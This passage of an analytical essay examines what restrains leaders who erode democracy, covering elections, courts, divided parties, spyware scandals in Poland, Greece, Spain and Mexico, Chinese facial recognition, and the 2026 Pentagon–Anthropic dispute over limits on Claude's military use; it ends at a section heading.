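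This may be true of the many defeated candidates who conceded. Trump's own acceptance is weaker evidence, because state and local officials run American elections and a defeat this large would have been almost impossible to overturn. He also had much less to lose than in 2020, since his own office wasn't at stake. The day after the vote, he told reporters that he would probably get along with the Democrats "unless they want to be destructive", and pointed out that he had a veto (AsiaOne, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*, 2026). Maduro was in a similar position when he conceded the opposition's landslide in the 2015 legislative election.

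The new Congress that sits from January 2027 will be the first of Trump's presidency in which Democrats control both chambers, so it can investigate him and block his nominees. If Haggard and Kaufman are right about the legislature, his attempts to expand his power should slow down or meet more resistance. If he responds by relying even more on executive orders, control of Congress will have mattered less than their theory implies.

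### Leaders who could have stayed

George Washington, Nelson Mandela and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva are the usual examples of leaders who gave up power when they might have kept it. Their choices are evidence of conviction only to the extent that they could have stayed in power and had something to gain by staying.

No law limited Washington to two terms, and he would almost certainly have won a third in 1796. But he was 64 and tired of attacks in the newspapers, and he had already wanted to retire four years earlier, so he didn't need strong principles to leave. His resignation as commander of the army in December 1783 is stronger evidence of conviction. Congress was weak and owed the officers money, and that March some of them had circulated a call to defy it. Washington talked them out of it. He never asked the army to act against Congress, so nobody knows whether it would have followed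 him.

Leaving office is also different from tolerating opposition. In 1794 Washington told Congress that "self-created societies", political clubs critical of his government, had helped stir up an armed revolt against a whiskey tax. He never tried to ban the clubs, but he didn't regard organised opposition as a normal part of politics.

Mandela retired in 1999, although South Africa's constitution allowed him a second term. He was 80, had long promised to serve only one term, and had already left much of the daily work of governing to his deputy, Thabo Mbeki. His party, the African National Congress, easily won the next election, so its opponents gained nothing from his departure.

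A 1995 court case is better evidence, because Mandela lost it to his rivals. He had amended a local government law by proclamation, and the Western Cape's provincial government, controlled by the party that had ruled under apartheid, challenged the changes. The Constitutional Court struck the proclamations down, and he publicly accepted the ruling at once. He had practical reasons to accept it, since defying the court might have wrecked a fragile political settlement and frightened investors. But the court was less than a year old and had no record of ruling against presidents, and a leader as popular as Mandela could have tried defying it.

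Mandela also wrote in his autobiography that he was relieved when his party fell short of two thirds of the seats in 1994, because with that many it could have written the constitution alone. Orbán used a two-thirds majority to do exactly that. Mandela's relief is only a statement, though, because he never had such a majority and so never had to refrain from using it.

Lula was the most constrained of the three. He finished his second term as Brazil's president at the end of 2010 with approval ratings above 80 per cent. The constitution barred a third consecutive term, and he publicly rejected a proposal by some of his allies to change it. An amendment needed three fifths of the votes in both chambers, and in December 2007 his government had failed to get that many in the Senate to extend a tax. A campaign for a third term could easily have failed and split his coalition. He also gave up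 relatively little by leaving, because his chosen successor, Dilma Rousseff, won the election and the constitution let him return later, which he did in 2023. Still, Álvaro Uribe of Colombia was seeking a third term in the same years, so a popular president could be tempted to try even when he might fail.

### The cases nobody collects

Researchers find takeovers far more easily than they find restraint. All sixteen of Haggard and Kaufman's countries experienced backsliding. Such a sample can support the claim that a leader needs control of the legislature to carry out a takeover, since one clear takeover without it would count against the claim. It can't show how many leaders gained that control and left the courts alone. Riedl and colleagues chose five of their fifteen cases because those countries had recovered, but they had also declined first.

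The well-known examples of restraint are a skewed sample. People remember Washington and Mandela partly because they gave up power, and admirers wrote much of what we know about their motives. A president who considers packing a court and decides against it may never tell anyone. The clearest case of internalized pluralism is a president who never considers it, but he leaves no decision to study.

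Hungary had a government of this lesser-known kind before Orbán's. In 1994 the Socialists, successors to the old communist party, and their liberal partners won 72 per cent of the seats, a larger share than Fidesz and its ally won in 2010. They could have written a new constitution alone. Instead, in 1995 parliament adopted an amendment requiring four fifths of its members to approve the procedure for drafting one, which meant the government needed opposition votes.

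Conviction may not be the whole explanation. The Socialists couldn't reach two thirds without the liberals, who had reason to want protection from them. As former communists hoping to join the European Union, the Socialists also needed to look like democrats. But both parties gave up a power they held together, and Fidesz faced many of the same outside pressures after it won in 2010, when Hungary was already in the EU. The coalition lost the 1998 election to Orbán and left office. A later government with two thirds of the seats could still repeal the coalition's amendment, and Fidesz did so in 2010.

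## What has stopped leaders who were weakening democracy

Voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power on 12 April 2026, under an electoral system that his own party had designed. An election stops a leader by removing him. Other checks block a particular act, as a court does when it strikes down a law, or make the act riskier, as the threat of prison does. None of these checks requires the leader to become more tolerant, so their successes are mostly evidence about enforcement rather than conviction.

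### Elections

Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 53 per cent of the vote, against 38 per cent for Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally. Turnout reached a record of nearly 80 per cent, according to *Elections in Hungary* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. Tisza's final total was 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026).

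The electoral rules had helped Orbán only as long as he led in the countryside. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, explains that some rural districts had about 30,000 voters and some city districts up to 90,000, so a rural vote counted for far more. A party that won enough of the countryside also got bonus seats. Earlier opposition coalitions had rarely campaigned outside the big cities, but Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, spent most of two years in the countryside and sometimes held six or eight rallies a day. In 2022, Fidesz had turned 54 per cent of the vote into 68 per cent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, notes that Tisza's result was almost the mirror image of this.

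Sasipornkarn and Janjevic (2026) report in *Hungary election* that Orbán conceded a "painful" defeat. OSW thinks the size of the defeat left him little scope to challenge the result, so his concession, like Maduro's in 2015, is weak evidence that he tolerates opposition from conviction.

*The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh, 2026) concludes that governments like Orbán's are more vulnerable than they look if the opposition adapts and coordinates. Most such governments still win elections. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* (Hern and Jacob) covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent who was eroding democracy, or his party, sought re-election and, in 30 cases, lost. In countries that were still democracies, they lost 22 of 54 elections (41 per cent), compared with 8 of 51 (16 per cent) in autocracies. Elections therefore seem most likely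 to remove such leaders early, before they control the media and the vote count. But part of the gap may exist because leaders who survive long enough to build an autocracy were more popular or more skilful from the start.

Hern and Jacob also compare visible repression, such as jailing opposition leaders or closing media outlets, with quieter measures, such as packing a court or changing the rules on media ownership. Incumbents who repressed visibly were more likely to lose, mainly in democracies. If that is because voters punish visible repression, ambitious leaders have good reason to prefer the legal methods that Bermeo describes. But each estimate relates defeat to a single factor, without adjusting for the economy or anything else, and governments may turn to open repression because they expect to lose. Incumbents also lost more often where checks and balances were weaker, which doesn't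 fit well with the idea that voters overlook quiet changes.

### Why voters are an unreliable check

Voters can also notice an abuse and forgive it. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies, age, profession and other features varied randomly. In seven of the choices, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party, while in another four neither candidate had.

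Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. In contests that combined parties and policies as real elections usually do, the loss was only 3.5 points, so a candidate heading for 54 per cent would still win.

Party loyalty explains much of this leniency. When the candidates came from different parties and neither had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate had taken such a position, 54.8 per cent still did, so the candidate lost only about 13 per cent of his supporters.

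Most respondents had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance is not the main problem. They preferred democracy but often cared more about other things. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic positions about four times as heavily as those who strongly favoured one side. In a primary, voters can reject a candidate without helping the other party, but the penalty in contests within a party was still only 13.3 points, compared with 10.4 between parties. Supporters of the other party would have punished a candidate most, but most states bar them from his primary.

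Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, a 2017 special election in Montana for the US House of Representatives. On the eve of the election, one candidate assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast after the news broke. Voters in politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by voting across party lines, but in heavily partisan precincts even such a visible offence made little difference.

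A government that is weakening democracy can still lose power because it governs badly. V-Dem notes in a January 2025 policy brief that would-be autocrats who fail have typically made critical errors, such as mismanaging the economy or allowing high-level corruption. Magyar campaigned against corruption and poor public services as well as for democracy. Some of his voters may have helped save Hungarian democracy mainly because they wanted better hospitals, and they might not have voted out a leader who ran the hospitals well.

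### Courts and legislatures

Courts and legislatures can block a leader between elections. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) compares 22 countries where democracy declined with 13 where it did not, even under populists whose respect for constitutional limits was doubtful. The 13 come from a 2024 book by the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who argues that alarm about populism is overdone. This group includes 23 leaders, among them Peru's Pedro Castillo.

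The table shows averages calculated from Kaufman's figures for each country. Judicial independence is scored from 0 to 4, and anything below 1 means the highest court almost always sides with the government.

| Countries | Judicial independence before | Judicial independence after | Ruling party's largest share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 that became autocracies | 2.1 | 0.8 | 66% |
| 10 that declined but stayed democracies | 2.6 | 1.8 | 57% |
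| 8 in Latin America that did not decline | 2.5 | 2.7 | 35% |
| 5 in Eastern Europe that did not decline | 2.9 | 3.0 | 45% |

The ruling party's share of legislative seats distinguishes the countries that declined from the others better than the strength of their courts does. The ruling party won a majority in 20 of the 22 countries that declined, but held even half the seats in only three of the other 13. The Latin American countries that avoided decline started with courts no stronger than those of the countries in the second row. The later fall in judicial independence is part of the decline, so it can't also explain it. The seat figures have a similar but smaller flaw, because some leaders won their largest majorities after they began tilting the rules. The boundary between the first two rows is also uncertain, and Kaufman places India on different sides of it in different tables.

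A leader without enough votes in the legislature may be unable to pass his changes. The Czech parliament rejected an attempt by Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's government to abolish the Senate and adopt an electoral system that would have helped him win a majority. In Poland, the Law and Justice party had a majority in the lower house but too few votes to rewrite the constitution as Orbán had. It did great damage to democracy over eight years but still lost the 2023 election. However, a hostile legislature cannot always protect itself, as Fujimori's self-coup showed.

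V-Dem is more pessimistic about legislatures. Its brief says they can do very little once decline has started, while a strong judiciary makes a breakdown less likely. Timing helps reconcile the two accounts. A leader who is already dismantling democracy usually controls the legislature, so a legislature protects democracy mainly by staying out of his control. Judges often stay in office longer than one parliament and can keep blocking him until he replaces them.

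Even courts in countries with very low scores for judicial independence have stopped presidents. The Dominican Republic scored about 1, but its constitutional court ruled against President Danilo Medina's attempt to run for a third term. South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye, although the country scored 0.76. Both presidents had already lost the support of part of their own party. Judges probably find it much easier to rule against a president whose allies are deserting.

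### Divided parties and patient oppositions

A party can stop its leader by withholding its votes or nominating someone else. Medina's rivals inside his party joined opposition legislators to defeat a constitutional amendment that would have reversed the court's ruling. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's party held a large majority but split after he left office, and Kaufman credits the split with preventing his return to the presidency. Colleagues who want the top job themselves can restrain a leader even if they don't care much about democracy. Term limits help them by setting a date when the job should become vacant.

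Several pressures often combine to stop leaders who are weakening democracy. *What halts democratic erosion?* (Laebens and Lührmann, 2021) examines Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where democracy had declined substantially but not broken down. In each, term limits or independent courts helped stop the decline when an economic downturn or public anger about corruption also gave civil society, rival politicians or other institutions an opening. In South Korea, President Park Geun-hye's approval rating had fallen to about 5 per cent by November 2016, so legislators in her party had more to fear from defending her than from removing her. The study covers only countries where the decline stopped, so it can't show how often the same pressures fail.

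The political scientist Laura Gamboa, whose work Kaufman discusses, argues that oppositions should avoid tactics such as riots and boycotts and try to divide the leader's coalition. Her main example of success is Colombia. Álvaro Uribe's supporters never held much more than 40 per cent of the seats in Congress, and his opponents there forced him to scale back a plan to expand presidential power. A court later kept him from a third term. Venezuela's opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, and Hugo Chávez's side won every seat. But Chávez had a much stronger position in the legislature than Uribe did, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the boycott mattered.

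According to V-Dem, attempts to remove a leader unlawfully are the most likely to end in democratic breakdown. Mass protest has helped to reverse many declines, but it can also provoke more repression. Opposition coalitions seem to work best when parties form them early, but that is when parties have the least reason to cooperate. Kaufman explains that the threat is still unclear at that stage, and by the time everyone recognises it, the leader has more to offer potential partners and his opponents have fewer institutions left to use.

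### Checks that need few people and checks that need many

A constitutional court can block a law quickly because it needs only a few judges' votes, but its small size also makes it easy to take over. In El Salvador, President Bukele's allies replaced five judges in one evening. A plan that needs many officials or soldiers gives more people a chance to refuse, as some did when President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea. A leader who could replace those officials and soldiers with AI would face fewer refusals.

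Needing more people to carry out a plan restrains a leader more only if those people decide independently. Suppose that a plan fails if anyone it depends on refuses, and that each person has a one in ten chance of refusing. With five people, the plan fails 41 per cent of the time, and with fifty, it fails more than 99 per cent of the time. If all fifty follow the same party leader's decision, the chance of failure stays at 10 per cent. Narendra Modi's disciplined majority in India, with 55 per cent of the seats, therefore restrains him less than a larger but divided party restrained Medina.

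Elections are the hardest check to capture outright, because they involve far more people than any leader could dismiss or bribe. But about half the voters have to turn against the leader at the same time, and party loyalty makes their decisions far from independent. Elections are also one of the slowest checks, since they come only every few years. A country that relies on them alone gives a leader several years to change the rules for the next one.

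### Better checks or more restrained leaders?

Democracies that survived may simply have had leaders who wanted less power. Kaufman's comparison reduces this worry a little, since at least one expert had considered each of the 23 leaders in his second group dangerous. These leaders did not govern much calmer societies either. Experts rated Bulgaria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia almost as polarised as Hungary and Poland, and Argentina and Honduras about as polarised as Bolivia and Nicaragua. But a society's polarisation is weak evidence of what its leader wants.

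Babiš, Uribe and Ecuador's Lucio Gutiérrez tried to expand their power and other people stopped them, so their own restraint can't explain those outcomes. Restraint might explain why Argentina's Néstor Kirchner and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who had no legislative majority, did not challenge the constitution. Kaufman says they "wisely avoided" doing so, which assumes they were being strategic, but they may never have wanted to challenge it.

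The three governments in the second group that held at least half the seats are more informative. They were led by Alan García in Peru after 1985, Simeon Saxe-Coburg-Gotha in Bulgaria after 2001 and Robert Fico in Slovakia after 2012. Fico generally left democratic institutions alone in that period. Conviction may have played a part, though none of the three had close to two thirds of the seats.

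Orbán and Bukele are the best reply to the objection, because each went much further in weakening democracy once he had a two-thirds majority. Checks had probably restrained both men before then, whether or not they restrained milder leaders elsewhere. Two cases can't show how much of the difference between countries comes from checks, but they show that checks can matter a great deal when a leader is willing to abuse power.

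### Recovery, and whether it lasts

Most democracies that begin a serious decline break down. V-Dem counts 49 episodes of decline since 1994 with a known outcome, and democracy broke down in 41. Kaufman finds a lower rate, 12 of 22 countries, because he selects cases differently and includes some where the decline was still under way. V-Dem also finds that democracy returned after 54 per cent of the breakdowns in the past thirty years.

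Successful recoveries usually started early. On average, people halted the decline within four years and reversed it within six, or roughly one electoral cycle. No country, except possibly Bolivia, had regained its earlier level of democracy after declining for more than ten years. Acting early may make opponents' task easier, but weak autocrats may also fall sooner whatever their opponents do. V-Dem published these figures before Orbán's defeat, and what happens in Hungary will now be a test of them.

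Many recoveries don't last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, about 82 per cent of those that recovered kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 per cent have not. The two that did, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

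Bianchi and colleagues put part of the blame on the previous leader's appointees and laws, and part on new leaders who like the powers they inherit. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema was jailed on false treason charges before he won the presidency in 2021. He decriminalised criticism of the president, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organising. His imprisonment, like Orbán's years in opposition, evidently did not make him tolerant enough to give up those methods.

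Poland's new government has had the opposite difficulty, because it can't amend the constitution without its opponents' support, and the president and the Constitutional Tribunal can block ordinary laws. Kaufman reports that the country's liberal democracy score fell from 0.82 in 2014 to 0.44 in 2023 and had recovered only to 0.62 in 2024. Institutions that slow down an autocrat can also slow down later efforts to repair the damage he did, especially if he has filled those institutions with his supporters.

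Magyar's party, Tisza, has the votes to change the constitution, which Poland's government lacks. Orbán's appointees still held many posts when Magyar took office. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele (2026) calculated that only five of the fifteen constitutional judges would finish their terms within four years, and warned that Orbán's appointees could veto the budget and force a new election. Tisza responded by changing the constitution. According to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), a June amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. In July, Tisza introduced age limits for constitutional judges. President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally who had refused to resign, then signed an amendment ending his own term, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president Tamás Sulyok signs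 constitutional amendment ending his own mandate* (2026).

OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) describes these changes as an attempt to dismantle Orbán's system and restore the rule of law. Sadurski is less sure and writes that Magyar has chosen to "fight fire with fire". Magyar's age limits resemble Orbán's law forcing judges to retire, but the judges they affect owed their posts to Fidesz, so leaving them in place would not have been neutral either.

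The eight-year limit should eventually apply to Magyar too, but a party with two thirds of the seats can repeal it. Because parliament can hardly restrain him for now, how he treats Fidesz will be better evidence of his convictions than most leaders provide. The evidence will be imperfect because he still has a strong financial reason not to capture the courts. Scheppele notes that the European Union has agreed to release 16.4 billion euros to Hungary on conditions that include restoring judicial independence.

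## How elected governments have used surveillance tools and AI

Spying on rivals is easier to hide than a self-coup or staying in office past a term limit, because the target of good spyware may never learn that the government has read her messages. Whether a leader does it is therefore a partial test of conviction. If he refrains, fear of the consequences explains less of his restraint than it would with a self-coup.

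In the worked example with a leader and a restrainer, even a leader with no scruples complied when the court had a one in two chance of stopping him. If the abuse is secret and the court, though no weaker, has only a one in five chance of learning about it, the attempt fails just one time in ten. The leader's expected payoff from the attempt then rises from −5 to 7, so he holds back only if his inner aversion, *v*, is at least 7.

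### Poland

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets an operator read a phone's messages and files and switch on its microphone and camera. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began using it in 2017, under the Law and Justice government. According to Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026), the spyware was used to target hundreds of people, including Krzysztof Brejza, who headed the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. State television published messages from his phone, and a court later ordered it to apologise.

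In December 2021 Poland's prime minister at first called claims of political use "fake news" and suggested that foreign agencies might have hacked the phones, as Tilles reported. His party, Law and Justice, now says that Pegasus was necessary to fight crime and that a court approved every use. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because applications for surveillance did not have to name the tool, so a judge could approve what looked like an ordinary wiretap without knowing that it would give access to everything on a phone. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Polish surveillance law gave people too little protection.

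Poland's parliamentary committee on the Pegasus scandal presented its final report on 1 December 2026. Monroy (2026), in *Pegasus scandal in Poland*, reports that the committee has sent prosecutors eleven notifications of suspected crimes. Prosecutors have questioned 236 witnesses, granted 44 people victim status and identified nine suspects. The people the committee holds politically responsible include the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, the former coordinator of the secret services Mariusz Kamiński, and his deputy Maciej Wąsik (posts from Teraz.sk's *Komisia pre kauzu Pegasus podala 11 trestných oznámení*, 2026). Ziobro received asylum in Hungary under Orbán, left for the United States after Orbán's defeat, and now faces an extradition request.

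The committee also criticises Bogdan Święczkowski, who as a prosecutor wrote in a July 2017 legal opinion that the police could use such software under certain conditions. The Constitutional Tribunal declared the committee unconstitutional in 2024, before Święczkowski became the Tribunal's president.

The people running these investigations have an interest in the result. Prime Minister Donald Tusk says the previous government monitored him, his family and his lawyer, and he has called that government an "organised criminal group". Courts have yet to test the case against the nine suspects. But while Law and Justice was still in power, a European Parliament committee of inquiry had already described Polish use of Pegasus as part of a system "designed to keep the ruling majority and the government in power", according to the Parliament's *Spyware*.

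Poland's government also had less secrecy than it may have thought. Its security agency has since found that NSO kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones, and that the anti-corruption bureau lacked passwords to many administrator accounts (Smalley (2026), in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*). The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, confirmed in parliament that NSO had the technical means to read what the bureau collected. He did not say whether it had ever done so, but if it had, a foreign company would have known things about the Polish government that Polish judges did not.

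### Greece

The Greek affair began in 2022, when Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of a centre-left party, said that they had been targets of surveillance. The national intelligence service had monitored both men through ordinary wiretaps approved by a prosecutor. Somebody had also tried to infect their phones with Predator, a spyware program sold by the Athens firm Intellexa, and had succeeded with Koukakis's phone.

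Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis put the intelligence service under his own office soon after he took power in 2019. The head of the service and Mitsotakis's chief of staff later lost their jobs over the surveillance scandal. Mitsotakis called the monitoring of a political opponent a mistake, said he hadn't known about it, and denied that his government had used Predator spyware. He survived a no-confidence vote and won re-election in 2023.

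Greek investigators have since found traces of Predator on dozens of phones. In July 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor cleared state agencies of involvement and shelved that part of the case. In February 2026 a court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three other people of breaching the confidentiality of personal data. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that each of the four was sentenced to more than 126 years in prison, capped at eight, and that an appeal hearing is due in December. Dilian says he will not be a scapegoat, because his company sold the technology only to governments.

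If that defence is true, some government infected the phones, and the Greek government had the most obvious interest in several of the targets. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası*, the victims' lawyer says Dilian told an Israeli court that he had sold the program to Greek state authorities. This is a lawyer's account of a convicted man's testimony, so it needs checking. The lawyer has asked the Supreme Court to reopen the shelved case (Κοντοπούλου (2026), in *Νέο αίτημα στον Άρειο Πάγο για ανάσυρση από το αρχείο της υπόθεσης*). Koukakis has gone to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining that Greece never investigated properly. Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) also reports that the ruling party blocked key witnesses in a parliamentary inquiry in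 July.

The European Parliament's committee judged Greece less harshly than Poland. It thought Greek officials had used spyware case by case for political and financial gain, not as part of an authoritarian strategy. But it found that legal changes had weakened safeguards. In 2021, for example, the Greek parliament stopped the communications privacy authority from telling people that the state had monitored them on national security grounds. Koukakis had asked the authority about his own phone the year before.

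### Spain and Mexico

In April 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported spyware attacks, mostly using Pegasus, on at least 65 people linked to Catalonia's independence movement. The head of Spain's intelligence service told a closed parliamentary committee that a judge had approved surveillance of 18 people, including Pere Aragonès, who later became president of Catalonia. The government dismissed the intelligence chief, although the national ombudsman found the 18 authorisations lawful.

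The European Parliament's committee could not establish who had authorised the use of spyware against the other 47 people, and it asked Spain for a full investigation. It also described Spain's justice system as independent, with sufficient safeguards. Nobody has publicly justified those 47 cases. A prime minister could defend the 18 others by pointing out that Catalan leaders had attempted an illegal secession in 2017, and a judge evidently accepted a reason like this.

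Mexico bought Pegasus earlier than any of these countries. In 2017, under President Enrique Peña Nieto, Citizen Lab and Mexican digital rights groups reported that operators had targeted journalists, anti-corruption campaigners and the international experts investigating the disappearance of 43 students. His successor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, had long complained that governments spied on him, and he promised to stop the spying. Yet researchers later found infections from 2019 to 2021 on the phones of journalists and a human rights defender, and leaked army documents tied the military to the surveillance of the defender. The targets eventually included López Obrador's undersecretary for human rights, Alejandro Encinas, who was investigating army abuses. López Obrador said his government did intelligence work and did not spy.

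Nobody has shown that he ordered any of this. Either he knew and allowed it, or the army spied on one of his officials without his permission, in which case the surveillance is evidence about the generals rather than him. Mexican courts have clarified little. In January 2024 a judge acquitted the only person tried for spying on the journalist Carmen Aristegui, while accepting that somebody had tapped her phone.

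### Who held governments to account

Rapporteur Sophie in 't Veld said when the European inquiry ended in 2023 that "not one government has really been held accountable". Since then, Poland has gone furthest towards accountability, and only because voters replaced the government that bought Pegasus with one that could open the files. In Greece, where the government stayed in office, only private individuals linked to the company that sold the spyware have been convicted so far.

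The European Parliament could investigate while the governments concerned were still in power, but it couldn't compel them to do much. According to TRT World's *Four EU states failed to cooperate in spyware probe*, a draft report criticised Spain, Greece, Hungary and Poland for not cooperating. Members also had political allies to protect. Agence Europe reported that the centre-right group was expected to abstain on Greece and the centre-left group on Spain, where their respective allies governed. Parliament adopted its recommendations by 411 votes to 97 (European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission*), but Monroy notes that they included neither the moratorium many members had wanted nor any binding consequences for governments.

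### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Spyware takes labour because someone has to choose the targets and read the data it collects. In Poland, it was used on only about 600 targets in roughly five years. AI removes much of that work, and facial recognition is the best-studied form of AI surveillance.

Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with data on local unrest. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after protests. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, which affects how much people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Directly comparing places that had bought more with those that had bought less would have been misleading, because the first group had more unrest to begin with. Good weather led to a smaller increase in unrest in places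 that had already acquired more facial recognition, so the technology probably did suppress protest. The firms that won these contracts also went on to develop more new software for both the state and commercial customers.

The unrest data come largely from news reports. If the same authorities became better at suppressing news, some of the missing protests may have happened but gone unreported. The study also does not show how identification deters protest. Protesters may fear arrest, or the police may find the organisers before anything starts.

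A democracy can buy the same cameras as China, and its citizens may also dislike being recognised, but they don't automatically face the same punishment. A protester identified by the Chinese police can't count on an independent judge, an opposition lawyer or a critical newspaper. A protester in a working democracy usually risks much less, and the government risks losing votes if it punishes too many people.

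Hungary offers limited evidence that cameras deter protesters mainly where people expect the state to act on the footage. In March 2025 Orbán's majority passed a law that let the authorities ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. More than 100,000 marched that June, far more than in previous years, and the police then said they would not penalise participants. One march can't settle how surveillance affects protest. People at a huge event with international attention were safer than people at a small local protest would be, and the threat itself had publicised the march. An elected leader who controlled the courts could probably expect results closer to China's.

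### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its contract terms allowed the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision.

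In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. American agencies can buy some commercial data about citizens without a warrant, for instance, but until recently few had the staff to piece together millions of people's lives from it.

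The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

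#### The government's reasons

The administration's main argument is that the president, whom voters elect to command the armed forces, should decide how the military uses Claude, rather than a company nobody elected. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. An official could sincerely mean that and still object to a supplier writing limits into a contract, because a war might raise cases that neither side had foreseen.

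There is also a practical argument that a commander who relies on Claude needs to know it won't refuse halfway through an operation. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges worried that an AI model is unpredictable and might not work as the government wants. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them calling it "a fundamental black box".

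#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The official justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The department at first said that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models, then dropped the claim. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger, and that the department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

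On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The California ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned panels that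 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if the government had a good reason to drop Anthropic, it could have had a bad reason to punish it. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Worries about reliability explain why the Pentagon wouldn't want Claude in its own systems, but not why a contractor that makes boots for the army should stop using it for payroll. The restriction on contractors is therefore better evidence about tolerance than the decision to drop Anthropic, and it resembles the administration's orders against law firms.

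It isn't evidence that anyone planned to spy on Americans, but if someone did, Anthropic would probably not find out. Its limits were purely contractual, and it couldn't directly see how the department used Claude, whereas NSO could look into the Polish system. A supplier with NSO's access could detect abuse and cut off the customer, but it could also spy on the customer, which no defence ministry is likely to accept.

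### Export controls and early access

The conflict widened in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

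The security case for early access is strong. A model that can break into computer networks may do serious harm soon after its release, so officials have good reason to test it first and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Export controls also have the ordinary purpose of keeping dangerous technology from foreign rivals. But Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the order came. The timing is suspicious, though it doesn't prove a motive, and the request to OpenAI suggests that retaliation wasn't the only motive.

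The lack of information is a more serious problem. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how the testing framework works. The public knows a good deal about the Pentagon dispute because Anthropic sued and a judge made the government produce its records. A company that quietly agrees to delay or alter a model leaves no such record. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether officials were using the framework only to check for dangerous capabilities or also to favour companies that please the president.

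### How much a hidden tool reveals about a leader

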